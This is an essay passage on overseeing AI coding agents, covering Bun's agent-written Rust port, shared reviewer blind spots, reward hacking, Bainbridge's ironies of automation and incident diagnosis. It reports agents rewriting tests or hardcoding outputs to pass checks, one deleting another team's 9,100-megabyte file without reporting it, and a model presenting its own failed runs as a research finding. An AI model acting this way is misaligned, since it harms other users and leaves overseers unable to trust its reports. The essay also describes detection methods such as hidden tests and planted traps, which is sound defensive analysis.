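Claude agents wrote Bun's Rust code, and other Claude agents reviewed it. Sumner separated the two jobs because he thinks an agent that has written code, like a human author, is biased towards getting it accepted. A reviewer without the author's reasoning should be less inclined to agree, but separating the jobs doesn't give the reviewer any knowledge that the author lacked.

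The effect of a shared gap in knowledge is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of faults that no copy of a model can recognise, and *q* the probability that one reviewer misses any other fault. If the reviewers' remaining mistakes are independent, the probability that all *n* of them miss a fault is:

```
P(all miss) = s + (1 − s) × q^n
```

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, two reviewers together miss 4%. Now suppose half of the missed faults, or 10% of all faults, are ones that no copy can recognise (*s*), and each copy independently misses about 11% of the rest (*q*). Two reviewers then miss just over 11% of all faults, and ten still miss about 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why more copies of one reviewer can't replace a different kind of check.

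There is some evidence that models judge their own work too kindly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse. However, a model could overrate its work and still spot a particular fault in it, such as a reversed condition in code.

Bun's regressions don't settle the matter either. Claude missed them as both author and reviewer, but the tests also failed to catch them, and a Rust programmer reading quickly might have missed them too. Researchers could give faulty code to new copies of Claude, another company's model and experienced Rust programmers. If the copies of Claude missed the same faults and the others didn't, that would be good evidence of a shared blind spot. The faults would need to be unpublished, because newer models may have learned about Bun's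 from Sumner's account.

Having another company's model review the code is a sensible precaution for now. It may help less than expected, because companies train their models on much of the same public code.

### Agents that pass the checks by cheating

Relying on machine checks also means assuming that the agent is trying to do the task. An agent told to make every test pass could change a test's expected result or write a function that returns the right answers only for the tested inputs. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

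Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In results available in early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

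If agents had cheated in just 0.8% of the 1,211 pull requests that Copilot Cowork's engineers merged in a day, that would still be about ten pull requests, and at 4.1% it would be about fifty. These rates come from scenarios that aren't migrations, so the real figures could be very different. The choice of model clearly matters a lot, and a team can switch models without understanding its code any better.

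A low score also doesn't show that an agent does what its users want. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model with Gray Swan's best result as very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user meant. That is one commentator's opinion, but it bears on cases where an AI reviewer approves an agent's code. OpenAI also reports that one of its recent models has done worse work on some tasks without reporting it.

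Developers can sometimes catch an agent cheating without understanding the program. They can keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, or they can set traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, because people and AI judges are both unreliable at noticing. On the travel site, developers could leave a file of expected test results where the agent can open it and record whether it does.

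A trap catches only the kind of cheating its designer thought of. To guess where else an agent might cheat, somebody has to know what the tests leave out. For example, developers who know that the site's tests use simulated airlines that answer instantly can tell that an agent could break every timeout and still pass.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about people supervising machines they rarely operate is much older than coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft that were mostly automated. She observed that designers often automated a process because they considered operators unreliable, then left the operators an arbitrary collection of hard tasks that the designers couldn't automate.

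They also lost the practice they needed for the hard cases. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall that knowledge more easily if they use it often. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were "riding on their skills" from earlier manual work, which later generations wouldn't have. Sumner is in a similar position, since he learned to port programs by doing it line by line.

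An operator who takes over needs to know what the plant is doing now as well as how it works in general. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm without having been controlling the process has to act quickly on very little information.

Having people watch the machine doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for people to tell when a computer's decisions are wrong if it was installed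 because it made better decisions than they did.

Haldar applies Bainbridge's paper to coding agents, which he thinks are good enough to distance programmers from the code but not good enough to trust. The comparison is fair but imperfect. Reviewers keep getting new pull requests, unlike an operator watching a dial that doesn't move, although serious faults among those requests may be rare. Reviewers can also take a day over a change, while an operator may have only seconds. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't short of time, so the paper is more relevant to outages than to ordinary review. It is also an argument based on a small collection of studies and doesn't measure how much skill people lose.

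It warns that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. If the travel site retries every failed search, for example, customers may still see their fares while an airline gets slower, and the extra requests may slow it further. The engineers find out when the retries stop working. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. The site could follow this advice by alerting someone whenever retries rise above their usual level, even if customers haven't noticed anything.

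### Finding the cause of an outage

Suppose that a week after agents ported the travel site, it starts charging some customers twice. An engineer can stop the double charges by switching off bookings, but to find the cause, they have to trace the charges to retries, the retries to timeouts, and the timeouts to one setting that the port changed.

Engineers used to shorten this search by finding whoever wrote the code. The command `git blame` lists who last changed each line. In Maestro's podcast episode *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache points out that the command still gives a name, but that person may have prompted an agent to write the code and may not know it. An engineer who wakes that colleague for help may learn very little.

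The engineer may also be out of practice. InfoQ (2026) describes a "Leftover Principle", in which AI handles routine incidents and leaves people the unusual and ambiguous ones. PagerDuty expects engineers to lose the easy incidents that keep them familiar with a system. Great Circle (2026) adds that someone who was troubleshooting a service last week might notice a discrepancy that nobody else would. These arguments draw on experience and on Bainbridge, and none measures how much slower engineers become.

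Agents can diagnose failures too. They can search logs and code much faster than a person, and an agent that didn't write the port can study it as easily as one that did. Google's *AI in SRE* describes developing autonomous agents for complex on-call work. If such agents find causes reliably, diagnosis is no longer a reason for people to understand the code.

Slides in USENIX's *AI Agents for Incident Response* cite an older test in which the best agent found the cause of only 11.34% of 335 real failures from three companies' systems. Models sounded confident whether or not they were right. The best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the figure is very weak evidence of what agents can do now.

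In a more recent case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch AI and set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An agent that made the same kind of error on the travel site would blame the airlines for timeouts that its own port had caused. An engineer who knew about the thirty-second limit would be suspicious if every airline appeared to fail within thirty milliseconds. One example can't show how often agents make this kind of mistake.

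People can test an agent's diagnosis without knowing the code well. If the agent blames the timeout, the engineer can raise it on one server and see whether fares return there. Shared blind spots should also matter less in diagnosis than in review, because the agent can work from the failure. A reviewer of Bun's assertion had only two lines that looked alike, while someone investigating later knew that live updates had stopped and that debug builds still worked.

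Whether an agent helps an engineer work more effectively depends on how they divide the work. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made results worse, because the operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer. In another study, pilots reported planning more in an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. An engineer who repeats the agent's whole investigation would be in the operator's position. The engineer would be closer to the pilots' position if the agent searched the logs while the engineer decided what to do about customers with two seats.

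How well the team on call must already understand the code also depends on what it can switch off. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, because an operator can then look for the fault without hurrying. The travel site can suspend bookings for an hour and lose some sales. Its engineers could use that hour to learn a part of the code they had never read, with an agent's help. A program that controls an aircraft can't be shut down in flight, so the people responsible for it need to understand its code beforehand.

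For skills that people do need, Bainbridge suggested short periods of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so the training has to teach general ways of investigating. The travel site's team could have an engineer investigate one routine incident in ten before seeing the agent's answer. With forty incidents a month and an hour per investigation, this would take four hours a month. As agents prevent more incidents, the team would have to stage more practice ones. Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training.
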